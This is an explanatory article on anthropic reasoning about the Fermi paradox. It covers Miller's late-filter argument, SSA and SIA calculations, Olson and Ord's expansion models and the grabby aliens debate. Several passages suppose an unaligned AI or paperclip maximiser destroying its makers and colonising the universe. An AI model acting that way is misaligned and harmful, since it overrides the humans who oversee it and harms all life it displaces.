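Ivliev argues that civilisations have different values, so it would be strange if every one of them refused to expand. For the same reason, it would be strange if every expansion were restrained enough to be quiet. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to leave most of a planet unused, and one would be enough to change the galaxy visibly.

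### How fast expansion hides itself

An AI that used everything could still be hard to see coming if it travelled fast enough. If it set out from 100,000 light-years away at half the speed of light, the light from its departure would reach us 100,000 years before it did. At 99.9% of the speed of light, we would have about 100 years' warning. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argued that a young civilisation should expect an empty sky even if every civilisation launches an AI like this, because a civilisation can arise only in a place these AIs haven't reached.

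Another reader replied that this explains what such a civilisation would see, but not why it would exist so late. Many of the galaxy's planets are billions of years older than ours. If fast AIs were common, they would have taken those planets and ours long ago, and most civilisations with empty skies would have lived much earlier in the history of the universe. An AI that set out recently could be travelling too fast for us to have seen it yet, but one that left a star in our galaxy a billion years ago would already be here.

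*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2023) accepts that a hostile AI isn't a filter in the normal sense, but considers the extreme case of one that travels faster than light and conquers the entire universe in a fairly short time. Nobody would see it in advance, and everyone who ever looked at the sky would have to live before it arrived. This requires faster-than-light travel to be physically possible, and we have no evidence that it is.

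Even then, something other than the AI would have had to keep the sky empty until that moment, by preventing earlier civilisations from launching one. A fast-spreading AI can determine where and when observers live, because it takes the planets on which later observers would have evolved. But whatever keeps the number of expanding civilisations so low must act before any such AI begins to spread.

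## Miller's argument that observers arise just before a filter

An expanding AI would take the planets on which later observers would have evolved. Where a Great Filter stops every civilisation before an AI can expand, those planets stay free and new civilisations can keep arising for billions of years. Most civilisations might therefore live where there is a filter, even if filters are very rare.

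James Miller, of Smith College, made two separate claims in two short comments on LessWrong. The first, which is much easier to defend, is that most observers like us live in universes with a late filter. The second is that people who think about such questions live shortly before the filter strikes.

### The two comments

Miller wrote the earlier comment under an April 2015 post about the Fermi paradox. The comment starts from the idea that physics looks fine-tuned for life, meaning that life seems to need laws of nature within narrow limits. One explanation is that a huge number of universes exist, each with different laws, and observers find themselves only in the few that allow life.

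Miller suggested that our universe might also be fine-tuned for an empty sky. In a tiny share of the universes that allow life, some quirk of physics might make interstellar travel very hard, or create a trap that destroys every civilisation before it can spread. Civilisations like ours would keep arising in those universes. In the other universes that allow life, civilisations would often build paperclip maximisers, which would spread as fast as physics permits and leave no room for other civilisations. Universes with the quirk could therefore contain most civilisations, even if they are far rarer.

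A reader asked whether our existence alone was supposed to show that we live in such a universe. The reply was that the conclusion depends on both our existence and the Fermi paradox, and that even together they make it only highly probable.

The second comment appeared under *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, a LessWrong post of March 2016. The post begins with a puzzle. At least 100 billion people have lived, and a superintelligent AI may one day colonise the universe. It would be a remarkable coincidence to find yourself among the first thousand people trying to influence that event. The post concludes that we probably live in a simulation. Miller responded by sorting universes into three kinds:

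- **Lifeless universes**, where life never develops.
- **Unfiltered universes**, where life develops and nothing stops it, so that paperclip maximisers soon make new life impossible.
- **Filtered universes**, where life develops but a filter destroys civilisations before they can launch paperclip maximisers.

Miller wrote that most observers like us live in filtered universes, and that almost everyone who thinks about anthropics lives close to the time when the filter hits. If so, we should expect to find ourselves near that time, because vast numbers of civilisations reach the point of worrying about AI and none of them goes on to colonise anything.

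### Counting the civilisations

Neither comment contains any numbers, but a hypothetical example can illustrate the first claim. Of 10,000 universes, 9,000 are lifeless, 999 are unfiltered and one is filtered. Ten human-stage civilisations arise in each unfiltered universe before machines fill it, and a million arise in the filtered one.

| Kind of universe | Number of universes | Human-stage civilisations in each | Total civilisations |
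|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeless | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfiltered | 999 | 10 | 9,990 |
| Filtered | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filtered universe contains 1,000,000 of the 1,009,990 civilisations, or about 99%. If the civilisations all have similar populations, about 99% of observers at our stage live there, although only one universe in 10,000 has a filter.

The table treats all 10,000 universes as real, so the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is enough to reach Miller's conclusion. Under SSA, you are a random draw from observers who all exist, and 99% of those at our stage live in the filtered universe. Miller's first comment fits this reading because it begins with a huge number of actual universes.

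The result may change if only one universe exists and you don't know which kind it is. The numbers in the table then become probabilities: 90% for a lifeless universe, 9.99% for an unfiltered one and 0.01% for a filtered one. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you multiply each probability by the number of observers who could be you, so the odds are still 1,000,000 to 9,990 and the answer is still 99%.

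Under SSA, with a reference class of people at our stage, you can infer from your existence only that the universe is not lifeless. An unfiltered universe with ten civilisations contains someone like you just as surely as a filtered universe with a million. The odds therefore stay at 999 to 1 against the filter, so its probability is 0.1%.

The same figures give either 99% or 0.1%, depending on whether the other universes are real and which rule you accept. Someone who accepts SSA and starts with even odds on whether the other universes exist would end up at about 90%. A single universe had only a one in ten chance of containing life, so finding life raises the probability of many universes from 50% to about 91%, and the filtered universe gets 99% of that. But philosophers disagree about whether life in our universe is evidence for other universes at all.

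SSA can also give a 99% probability of a filter with a single universe if the reference class includes the machines. Suppose the AIs that fill an unfiltered universe count as as many observers as a million human-stage civilisations would contain. Only about one observer in 100,000 there would be at our stage, whereas every observer in a filtered universe would be at our stage. That shifts the odds from 999 to 1 against the filter to about 100 to 1 in favour. But a paperclip maximiser might be a single mind, or not conscious at all, and then it would hardly change the number of observers.

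### How Miller's argument differs from Grace's

One reader of the second comment said it summarised Grace's doomsday argument. Another, who had thought of the same idea a few days earlier, was less sure, because Grace seemed to be arguing about where the filter lies. In Miller's version, life can keep arising for long only if there is a late filter, since paperclip maximisers would otherwise take all the space. The first reader accepted the difference but pointed out that both arguments still place the filter in the future.

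Grace's and Miller's arguments differ in how they treat *p*, the chance that a planet reaches the human stage, and *q*, the chance that a human-stage civilisation expands. Grace takes the empty sky as given, which fixes the product of *p* and *q*, and uses SIA to argue that *p* is high and *q* is low. Miller can keep *p* the same in every universe where life develops and let *q* vary. A high *q* reduces the number of observers because the first civilisations to expand prevent later ones from arising.

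Grace therefore explains where the filter probably lies if the sky is empty, while Miller explains why universes without a filter contain so few observers. The two arguments complement each other, since the universes with the most civilisations at our stage have a high *p* and a very low *q*.

The empty sky also matters less to Miller's count, because a young civilisation in an unfiltered universe might see one too if it is the first in its region or if the machines travel almost as fast as light. In a 2020 lecture, summarised in *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020), Miller argued that we could see the edge of a region that paperclip maximisers had taken over, unless the region was growing at the speed of light.

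Miller's three kinds leave out a universe in which life is so rare that only one civilisation ever arises. In such a universe the whole filter is early, and the empty sky has a harmless explanation. If 1,000 of the 9,000 lifeless universes were of this sort, they would add only 1,000 civilisations to a total of more than a million, so the filtered universe would still have about 99% of all civilisations. But if only one universe exists and SSA is correct, an early filter would be about as likely as no filter, and a late one would have a probability of only 0.05%. To dismiss an early filter, Miller has to count observers as Grace does.

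### How fast an unfiltered universe closes

The example assumes that an unfiltered universe produces only ten civilisations before it fills up. Miller has good reason to expect fast expansion. In a more recent post, he argues that an unaligned superintelligence would probably spread through the universe as quickly as possible. As he put it in the 2020 lecture, the galaxy "is older than it is big", so even slow machines would have had time to cross it.

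But nothing can travel faster than light, so one paperclip maximiser cannot prevent new civilisations from arising throughout a whole universe at once. The argument therefore depends on how many civilisations arise in a region before the maximiser reaches it.

Suppose a new human-stage civilisation appears every thousand years in a galaxy like ours, which is about 100,000 light-years across. If nothing stops them, the first one launches machines that cross the galaxy at nearly the speed of light. Up to about a hundred more civilisations could arise in the next 100,000 years, in places the machines haven't reached. If a filter instead stops every civilisation before it launches such machines, and the galaxy stays habitable for five billion years, five million will arise, about 50,000 times as many. If one universe in a thousand has such a filter and the rest have none, about 98% of civilisations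 would arise in universes with a filter.

Slower machines weaken the argument. At 1% of the speed of light, they take ten million years to cross the galaxy, which leaves time for up to 10,000 civilisations. The factor falls to about 500, and the filtered share falls to about 33%.

The argument is weaker still if civilisations are rare. Suppose a new one appears only once in 100 million years. An unfiltered galaxy would then have one civilisation, because its machines would fill the galaxy long before a second appeared. A filtered galaxy would have fifty, and only about 5% of all civilisations would be in filtered galaxies. Miller's argument therefore works best if reaching our stage is easy, and the evidence from biology leaves that very uncertain.

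These figures treat each galaxy separately. If machines can also cross between galaxies, a single launch could prevent new civilisations from arising in many of them, and unfiltered universes would contain fewer civilisations. The size of this reduction depends on how often expansions begin and how fast they travel, and it can be calculated with cosmological models.

Machines would also have to take over planets with life, or planets where life might have begun. The restrained probes that Ivliev imagines would leave these planets alone. Even without a filter, a universe full of such probes could produce as many civilisations like ours as a universe with one.

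### A filter that almost never fails

Few dangers are reliable enough to create a filtered universe like the one in the example, where a million civilisations arise and none gets past the filter.

Suppose that civilisations arise one after another, each has the same chance *q* of expanding, and the first to expand immediately prevents any more from arising. On average, 1/*q* civilisations will arise, including the one that expands, so the average is ten if *q* is one in ten and a million if *q* is one in a million. Filtered and unfiltered universes therefore differ in degree. A universe where war destroys nine civilisations in ten still counts as unfiltered in the example, because the tenth soon fills it.

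This is why Miller, in the first comment, looks for the filter in the laws of physics. If those laws rule out interstellar travel, they rule it out for every civilisation, however careful or lucky. Physics could also contain a trap, such as an experiment that every advanced civilisation performs and that destroys it. A filter that depended on politics or psychology would have to produce the same outcome a million times, among species with nothing in common.

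The argument also depends on how likely such a law is before we count observers. In the example, a filtered universe produces 100,000 times as many civilisations as an unfiltered one, so counting observers can raise the odds of the law by a factor of at most 100,000. If there were one filtered universe for every 999 unfiltered ones, about 99% of civilisations would live under a filter. With one for every 100,000, the two kinds would contain equal numbers of civilisations. With one for every billion, only about 0.01% of civilisations would live under a filter.

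The factor could be much larger than 100,000. If a filtered universe had one human-stage civilisation for each of the roughly 10²² stars in the visible universe, it would produce 10²¹ times as many such civilisations as an unfiltered universe with ten. But nobody knows how to assign a probability to an undiscovered law of nature that leaves stars, chemistry and computers as they are but stops every civilisation from spreading. The conclusion depends on this prior, which could be one in a thousand or one in 10³⁰.

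### Should simpler universes get more weight?

The 2015 post's author replied that Miller was weighting universes in the wrong way. Miller imagined a collection of universes with different laws and counted the civilisations in each. The author preferred Solomonoff induction, which considers every universe that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Under this method, we should expect to find ourselves in the universe described by the simplest theory that explains what we observe.

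Under this method, each extra binary digit in the program halves a universe's weight. A special law that blocks expansion would have to appear in the program. If it took 17 more digits to write, roughly two characters of ordinary text, the universe's weight would fall by a factor of about 131,000, which would more than cancel the filtered universe's 100,000-fold advantage in the example. About 70 digits, or nine characters, would cancel even a 10²¹-fold advantage.

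This is a strong objection to a special law whose only important effect is to stop civilisations, but it is much weaker against a trap that follows from laws we already need to explain other things. For example, if ordinary physics makes interstellar dust fatal to every probe, the program is no longer than before. The 2015 post's author thinks that interstellar travel looks hard, but not hard enough to prevent slow colonisation, and that a physical barrier would therefore need unknown physics. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations support that view.

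The author also objected that the set of all possible laws is infinite and mostly irrelevant. Many of those laws might allow life unlike ours, so we are hardly a random sample of all possible sentient beings. It would be better to consider only universes whose physics matches what we have observed. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the matter, because our observations so far fit universes with and without a hidden trap.

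In the same reply, the author also counts observers, arguing that universes where advanced civilisations run enormous numbers of simulations would outweigh those where civilisations die, because the former contain far more observers like us. The disagreement is therefore about which universes are likely and which observers to count. Miller has since moved in the same direction. *Our Reality*, a later post by Miller and Turchin, proposes that we are probably in a simulation run by a paperclip maximiser.

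### Kinds of universe that are missing

Another reply to the second comment accused Miller of favouring his own hypothesis, since there are vastly more than three kinds of universe. Advanced civilisations might be abundant but nearly invisible, because the best computers could be small and extremely cold. The minimum energy needed to erase a unit of information rises with temperature, and is about a hundred times lower in deep space than in a warm room. So civilisations that cared mostly about computing might move away from their stars and ignore planets like ours.

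If one such universe is added to the 10,000 and also contains a million human-stage civilisations, the two crowded universes each have about half of all such civilisations. The chance that we live under a filter then falls from 99% to 50%. If quiet universes are ten times as common as filtered ones, the chance falls to about 9%.

The blogger who summarised Miller's 2020 lecture made a similar point about one of its analogies. Miller compared humanity to a person about to climb a mountain who believes that everyone who tried before died. The blogger imagined the climber nearing the summit and discovering that many people had already crossed, and that their descendants live on the other side in large villages the climber hadn't known how to find.

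The objection to Ivliev's quiet probes also applies to quiet universes, since a single civilisation with other preferences could visibly change the sky. The reply to Miller must therefore explain why cold, compact computers would suit nearly every goal. They may suit a machine whose goal is computation, but they would not suit one whose goal is to make paperclips.

### Are people who think about anthropics close to the end?

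Miller's second claim concerns time. Singling out people who think about anthropics is natural, because everyone who considers the argument belongs to that group. A reader of the March 2016 post pointed out that if your name is Alex, the probability that your name is Alex is one. Similarly, people who wonder about their place among all observers shouldn't be surprised to live in an age when people wonder about it. But they can ask how long such ages usually last.

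The dangerous period before expansion might be short because a civilisation probably starts to think about anthropics at about the same time as it learns to build computers. If expanding AI normally follows within a few centuries, a filter that always strikes before expansion has only those centuries in which to strike. The summary of Miller's 2020 lecture mentions a calculation that we could start to colonise the galaxy in 2614 at the earliest, which would mean the dangerous period lasts about six hundred years from now. It would be shorter if AI could start colonising sooner.

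But this reasoning applies only to filters that destroy civilisations. In the first comment, Miller allows for universes where interstellar travel is too hard, and a reader of the second also gave difficult space travel as an example of a late filter. Civilisations in such a universe can flourish at home for a very long time. Other planets also stay free for new life, so there can be as many civilisations like ours as in a universe with a deadly trap. In Miller's analogy, the mountain might be impossible to climb but pose no danger to anyone who stays at the bottom.

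Suppose the two kinds of filter are equally likely and allow equal numbers of civilisations. Suppose also that a deadly trap destroys civilisations 200 years after people begin to think about anthropics, while civilisations in universes where travel is impossible last another million years with a steady population. Then for every person who thinks about anthropics in a doomed civilisation, about 5,000 do so in a lasting one. Almost everyone who thinks about anthropics would therefore live in a civilisation that survives for a million years, rather than close to a disaster.

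We also know that we live near the start of the period, since people have reasoned this way for only a few decades. What we should conclude from that depends again on which universes exist and which rule we accept.

| What exists | Rule | Chance of disaster within the 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of universe | SSA | 50% |
| One kind, but we don't know which | SIA | 50% |
| One kind, but we don't know which | SSA, counting only people in the first 200 years | 50% |
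| One kind, but we don't know which | SSA, counting everyone who ever thinks about anthropics | 99.98% |

In the first three rows, both kinds of universe have the same number of people in our position, so counting them does not change the odds. The last row is the ordinary doomsday argument, since only one person in 5,000 in a lasting civilisation would live as early as we do. Miller's claim that observers arise just before a filter therefore needs either a prior reason to think the filter is deadly or a wide reference class under SSA.

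Rapid population growth would also put most people close to their civilisation's end, but only if it continued until then. If a population doubles every 50 years until a disaster wipes it out, half of all the people ever born will be born in the last 50 years, and three quarters in the last century. If the population instead levels off and stays steady for 10,000 years before the disaster, only about 1% of people are born in the final century. Fertility on Earth is already near replacement level, so we can't assume rapid growth until the end.

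Under SIA, we would learn little even from continued growth, because we know roughly when we live. The chance that we live just before a filter depends on how often civilisations that reach our size end soon afterwards. A civilisation that doubles in size twice more before it ends may have as many people in our position as one that doubles twenty times more.

Civilisations might also choose to stay at home, for instance because people prefer virtual reality. At the 2020 lecture, Miller answered that someone can still come and smash the server with a baseball bat. People living in virtual reality would need to protect the machines they depend on, which could give them a reason to control more of their surroundings. This is a fair objection to the idea that all civilisations would voluntarily give up expansion, but it doesn't apply if physics makes expansion impossible.

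### What happens as expansion comes closer

The 99% figure counts every civilisation that reaches the human stage. As humanity advances, it should compare itself only with civilisations that have got equally far. Every civilisation may get that far in an unfiltered universe, but many may have died on the way in a filtered one.

In the earlier example of 10,000 universes, the unfiltered ones contain 9,990 civilisations and the filtered one contains a million. If only one filtered civilisation in a thousand gets as far as we have, a thousand remain. They make up about 9% of the new total of 10,990 civilisations.

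| Share of filtered civilisations that get as far as we have | Number left | Chance that we live under the filter |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

No superintelligence exists yet, but Miller notes that the AI company Anthropic reportedly described "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its 2026 draft prospectus. If expanding machines are close and no filter has stopped us yet, that is evidence that none will stop us.

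The strength of the evidence depends on when the filter usually strikes. If it kills civilisations at random moments after they invent radio, each further step without a disaster is reassuring. If it is an experiment that nobody performs until just before launching the first interstellar probe, every filtered civilisation gets as far as we have, and the figure stays at 99%. The same is true if interstellar travel is impossible, because civilisations would discover that only when their probes failed. As a civilisation nears expansion, a filter that strikes early becomes less likely, but one that always strikes at the last moment does not, and less time is left before it strikes.

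In an unfiltered universe, the danger is that our own machines will destroy us and then spread, or that another civilization's will reach us. That danger and a filter ahead can't both be real, so Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, suggests that humanity should possibly be more optimistic if it has convincing evidence of both than if it has evidence of only one. If the two warnings seem equally convincing but at least one must be wrong, we have some reason to doubt the other as well.

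## Models of how expanding civilisations limit later observers

Machines could cross a single galaxy so quickly, on a cosmic timescale, that the first expansion there would probably be the last. Expanders would take longer to close off space to new life across the whole universe, and the outcome depends on how often expansions begin and how fast they travel. In 2015, the physicist S. Jay Olson published the first calculation that allowed for the growth of the universe. Later versions of the calculation estimate our own chances of expanding.

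### How quickly space closes

In Olson's model, expanding civilisations start at random places and times. Each sends self-copying probes from galaxy to galaxy in all directions, so its territory grows as a sphere, and no new civilisation arises inside it. All of them travel at the same speed *v*, a fraction of the speed of light, because each would run into roughly the same practical limit. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, write the share of space that is still open today as

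exp(−*γ* *q* *v*³ *s*), where

- *γ* is the rate at which human-stage civilisations appear in open space, per cubic billion light-years per billion years
- *q* is the chance that one of them goes on to expand
- *v*³ reflects the fact that a sphere growing twice as fast has eight times the volume
- *s* adds up the regions from which light could have reached us since each past date, giving more weight to dates when civilisations were more likely to appear. Its value is about 1,268.

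The product *γqv*³*s* is the average number of expansions that would have reached a given place by now. If expansions start independently, the chance that none has reached it is e to the power of minus that number.

Suppose *γq* is 0.01. At a typical density of galaxies, this means that one expansion begins every billion years among about 29 million galaxies.

| Speed (*v*) | Expansions that would have reached us | Share of space still open |
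|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 0.01% |

The same number of expansions can leave the universe almost untouched or almost full, depending on speed.

### Why SIA favours rare and slow expansion

In this model, the observers that SIA counts are those in human-stage civilisations that appear at the present date in open space. The number of such civilisations is proportional to *γ* × exp(−*γqv*³*s*). Olson and Ord work out what this implies for *q* and *v*:

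1. They know almost nothing about *γ*, so they give each factor of ten the same prior probability. The prior density is then proportional to 1/*γ*.
2. SIA multiplies this by *γ* × exp(−*γqv*³*s*). The 1/*γ* and the *γ* cancel, leaving only the exponential.
3. To find the total weight of a particular *q* and *v*, they add up the exponential over all values of *γ*. It stays close to one until *γ* approaches 1/(*qv*³*s*) and then falls rapidly, so the total is 1/(*qv*³*s*).
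4. Since *s* is the same for every hypothesis, SIA divides the prior for *q* by *q* and the prior for *v* by *v*³. The results then need rescaling to add up to one.

A low *q* or a low *v* gains weight because many more civilisations can reach our stage before expanders close the space.

If you initially think the fastest practical speed is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, SIA favours the slower speed by 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1, which raises the probability of the slower speed from 50% to 99.86%. If you think *q* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.001, SIA favours the smaller value by 500 to 1.

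Both results hold only if the range of plausible values for *γ* is very wide. The lowest value must be well below 1/*s*, or about 0.001, and the highest must be well above 1/(*qv*³*s*) for the smallest *q* and *v* considered. If *q* could be as low as one in 10,000 and *v* as low as 0.1, the top of the range must be far above 10,000. A *γ* of 10,000 corresponds to one human-stage civilisation per billion years for about every 29 galaxies, which Olson and Ord consider unremarkable.

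Someone whose views about biology made them certain that *γ* is below 0.0001 should hardly change their mind about *q* or *v*, because even expanders travelling at almost the speed of light would have closed only about 12% of space. The rule also fails for extremely small values of *q*, because the number of planets is limited. Even if every star produced a human-stage civilisation within ten billion years and expanders travelled at half the speed of light, values of *q* below about 10⁻¹⁸ would gain no further weight.

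Olson and Ord argue that SIA makes both our survival and our expansion less likely. They split *q* into the chance that a civilisation survives until it can expand and the chance that a survivor then expands. If the priors for these two chances are independent, SIA divides the prior probability of each possible value by that value. Someone who initially thinks a 90% and a 10% chance of survival equally likely should therefore favour 10% by nine to one.

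Your priors determine how much of the bad news is about survival. If you are sure that at least 90% of civilisations survive, SIA can shift your odds between any two survival rates by a factor of at most 1.11. If you also think that survivors might hardly ever expand, nearly all of SIA's effect is on your estimate of how often they expand.

### What a survey or a launch would change

Slow expanders take a long time to arrive, so we should be able to see many of them coming. An empty sky is therefore evidence against slow expansion. If a survey would have detected a fraction *f* of the expanders whose light has reached us, but found none, SIA divides the prior for *v* by *v*³ + *f*(1 − *v*³) instead of by *v*³. The lecture example then gives the following odds.

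| Share of expanders the survey would notice (*f*) | Odds for *v* = 0.1 over *v* = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 729 to 1 |
| 1% | 67 to 1 |
| 10% | 7.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 100% | even |

A perfect survey that found nothing would restore our original view of *v*, and even a poor one would make a large difference. Olson and Ord don't estimate *f* for the astronomical data we already have.

However, no survey changes the result for *q*, because surveys limit the number of expanders, which depends on the product *γq*, and a smaller *q* still allows a larger *γ*. Grace used the empty sky to fix how many civilisations expand, whereas this result requires only that nobody has taken over our part of space.

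Starting an expansion ourselves would restore our original view of *q*, but too late to help us predict whether we would succeed. We are 500 times as likely to start one if *q* is 0.5 as if it is 0.001, so doing so would exactly cancel SIA's 500 to 1 shift towards 0.001.

Olson and Ord suggest a test that could come sooner. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to develop tiny interstellar probes, has a target speed of 0.2 times the speed of light. If SIA is right, they expect its engineers to meet unforeseen difficulties and to find that the target is close to the highest practical speed for any civilisation. If much higher speeds proved practical, that would count against SIA or the cosmological model, and so against the pessimism about *q*. The strength of this evidence depends on how strongly SIA favours the slow limit. If existing observations would have revealed one expander in ten, SIA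 favours it by just 7.5 to 1, and a fast probe would be only mildly surprising.

### Should we expect to see anyone?

*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) uses the same approach to calculate what a survey should find. An expander is visible if its light has reached us but its probes have not. Under SIA, the chance that at least one is visible somewhere in the sky is 1 − *v*³, and the expected number is 1/*v*³ − 1.

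| Speed (*v*) | Chance that at least one is visible | Expected number visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 49% | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 3% | 0.03 |

A survey that covers only part of the sky is less likely to succeed. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey covered about 35% of it, which lowers the chance of success from 87.5% to 71% for civilisations expanding at half the speed of light, assuming that astronomers would recognise an expander in the data. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, models of this kind put such civilisations about a billion light-years away. Surveys of nearby galaxies, like that of Curtis and colleagues, therefore barely test the prediction.

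Fast probes travel close behind their light, so a search could succeed only between the arrival of the light and the arrival of the probes, a period that Aaronson's *Once we can see them, it's too late* describes as a tiny window. Olson's *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) adds that a sighting would be bad news for anyone hoping to expand across the cosmos. If the practical speed of expansion is above about 0.75 times the speed of light, a visible expander has already claimed much of the space we might have reached, and two of them would probably trap us between their territories.

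Olson's figures hardly depend on cosmology or the history of planet formation, which he finds suspicious. The prior for the rate of expansions can cover more than a hundred orders of magnitude, but SIA always narrows it to about three. He compares this confidence to that of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher and calls SIA the weakest link in the argument.

The model also suggests that life will eventually fill most of the universe if expanders travel fast enough. Even if a perfect survey found no expanders today, about 5% of space would stay untouched for ever if they travel at half the speed of light, and about 86% if they travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

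### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times longer. If planets around those stars can support advanced life, most of the opportunities for it to arise are still to come.

The hard-steps model makes our early arrival even more surprising. The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available, so with six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

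"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that expanding civilisations set a deadline for others to appear. These "grabby" aliens spread quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent anyone else from arising there. Once they fill the universe, no new civilisations can arise, so those that arise in unclaimed space must all appear about as early as we did. This would make our early arrival typical, although a future takeover can't have caused it.

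The model has three parameters, each of which Hanson and colleagues estimate to within about a factor of four.

The first is the power *n*, which they infer from Earth's history. The time remaining for complex life on Earth again suggests about four hard steps, but the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear suggest about twelve. They use six as a middle estimate and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

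The second is the overall rate at which grabby civilisations appear. If we have some chance of becoming one within the next ten million years, they argue, today's date is roughly a random draw from the dates on which such civilisations begin. They think this holds even if we never expand, just as you could estimate a strange planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping.

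The third parameter is the speed of expansion. When a grabby civilisation begins, others already control a third to a half of the universe on average. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see their regions, most of which would look larger than the full Moon. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues infer that these civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

Combining these, they estimate that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50% of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to two billion years. If there are six hard steps and civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated meeting times runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 billion years.

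### How many civilisations stay quiet

Hanson and colleagues fit their model only to civilisations that expand, which they call grabby. The number of civilisations that don't expand depends on *q*, the fraction of human-stage civilisations that become grabby, which the model does not estimate. If *q* is one in a thousand, there are about a thousand human-stage civilisations for every grabby one. Hanson and colleagues therefore ask how low *q* must be before we should expect even one other civilisation within reach of our searches. The table assumes six hard steps, expansion at nearly the speed of light and quiet civilisations that last a million years.

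| To expect one other civilisation... | *q* must be below about |
|---|---|
| active somewhere when the light now reaching us set out | 1 in 1,000 |
| at any time in our galaxy's past | 1 in 10,000 |
| active in our galaxy now | 1 in 10 million |

In a Twitter poll run by one of the authors, the median answer about humanity's chances implied a *q* of about 40%. At that value, the expected number of other civilisations in our galaxy's whole history is about 1/4,000. People who are optimistic about humanity's future should therefore doubt that radio searches will succeed. Hanson and colleagues also note that SIA weights hypotheses in proportion to their ratio of quiet to grabby civilisations, which is another form of Olson and Ord's division by *q*.

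### Does our early arrival show that expanders are coming?

In 2022 Tristan Cook rebuilt the model with a range of values for every parameter and tried several rules for anthropic reasoning. With one prior, meant to match existing estimates of how common civilisations are, the model gave these probabilities that we are alone in the observable universe, ignoring simulated observers:

| Approach | Probability or decision weight for being alone |
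|---|---|
| SIA | below 0.1% |
| SSA, counting only civilisations that haven't expanded | 89% |
| SSA, counting members of expanding civilisations too | 85% |
| Decision-based, valuing total welfare | 0.2% |
| Decision-based, valuing average welfare | 89% |

The last two rows show how heavily you should weigh each possible world when choosing what to do, given that anyone with exactly your evidence will make the same choice, so they are not ordinary probabilities. If you want to maximise total welfare, your choice matters most in worlds where many civilisations will expand and many copies of you belong to them. If you care about average welfare, it matters most where our civilisation would hold a large share of all resources, which is more likely if we are alone.

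Cook's result under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) conflicts with that of Hanson and colleagues, who in effect use SSA with a reference class of civilisations that haven't expanded. Cook argues that our early arrival is surprising only if there are many hard steps and many long-lived habitable planets, and that our situation is evidence against having both. Suppose half of all planets stay habitable for 5 billion years and half for 100 billion. With one hard step, about one civilisation in 21 arises on a short-lived planet. With six, only one in 64 million does. We live on a short-lived planet, so under SSA we should strongly favour one hard step, which makes our early arrival much less surprising.

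Hanson replied in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this calculation leaves out the deadline. If expanders will soon fill the universe, observers can't arise late on long-lived planets, so finding ourselves on a short-lived one is less surprising. He also objected that Cook's priors make a deadline unlikely from the start. They favour few hard steps, and their median for the longest time a planet can stay habitable is about ten billion years, while Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion. Cook did try a prior with a median of 500 billion years, but it still gave a 60% chance of less than one grabby civilisation per observable universe, too few to set a deadline.

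Hanson accepts that a small number of hard steps or short habitable lifetimes could explain equally well why we appeared when we did. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If Cook were certain that they could, his SSA result would also favour expanding civilisations.

The argument for a deadline has the same structure as the doomsday argument and the same weakness: it depends on who counts as an observer. Suppose a million civilisations would arise in a region without expanders, a thousand of them as early as ours, and only those thousand would arise with expanders. We would then be a thousand times more likely to find ourselves this early if there are expanders. But if the expanders also count as observers, and outnumber everyone in those thousand civilisations by a billion to one, we would be a million times less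 likely to find ourselves in one of the early civilisations with expanders than without them.

Under SIA, civilisations that might arise a trillion years from now make no difference, because they don't share our date. Our early arrival is therefore not a reason to expect a deadline. Cook's SIA result favours expanders instead because a universe with many civilisations like ours will usually contain some that expand.

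### Simpler and quieter versions

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, by David Kipping, criticises the grabby aliens model for relying on hard steps, an idea Mills and colleagues have challenged. If they are right, the case for a high *n* is much weaker. But Hanson and colleagues find that if planets around small stars are as suitable for life as others and can stay habitable for over a trillion years, we are among the earliest 1% of civilisations for any number of steps they consider. Our early date can therefore be puzzling even without a high *n*, but the model's specific meeting times depend on one.

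Kipping's own model has no hard steps. Its only inputs are the rate at which expansions begin in each galaxy, their speed and the earliest date at which they could start. If expansions could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. A rate about ten times higher than the one that fills half the universe would fill 99.9% of it, so the universe is partly full only within a narrow range of rates.

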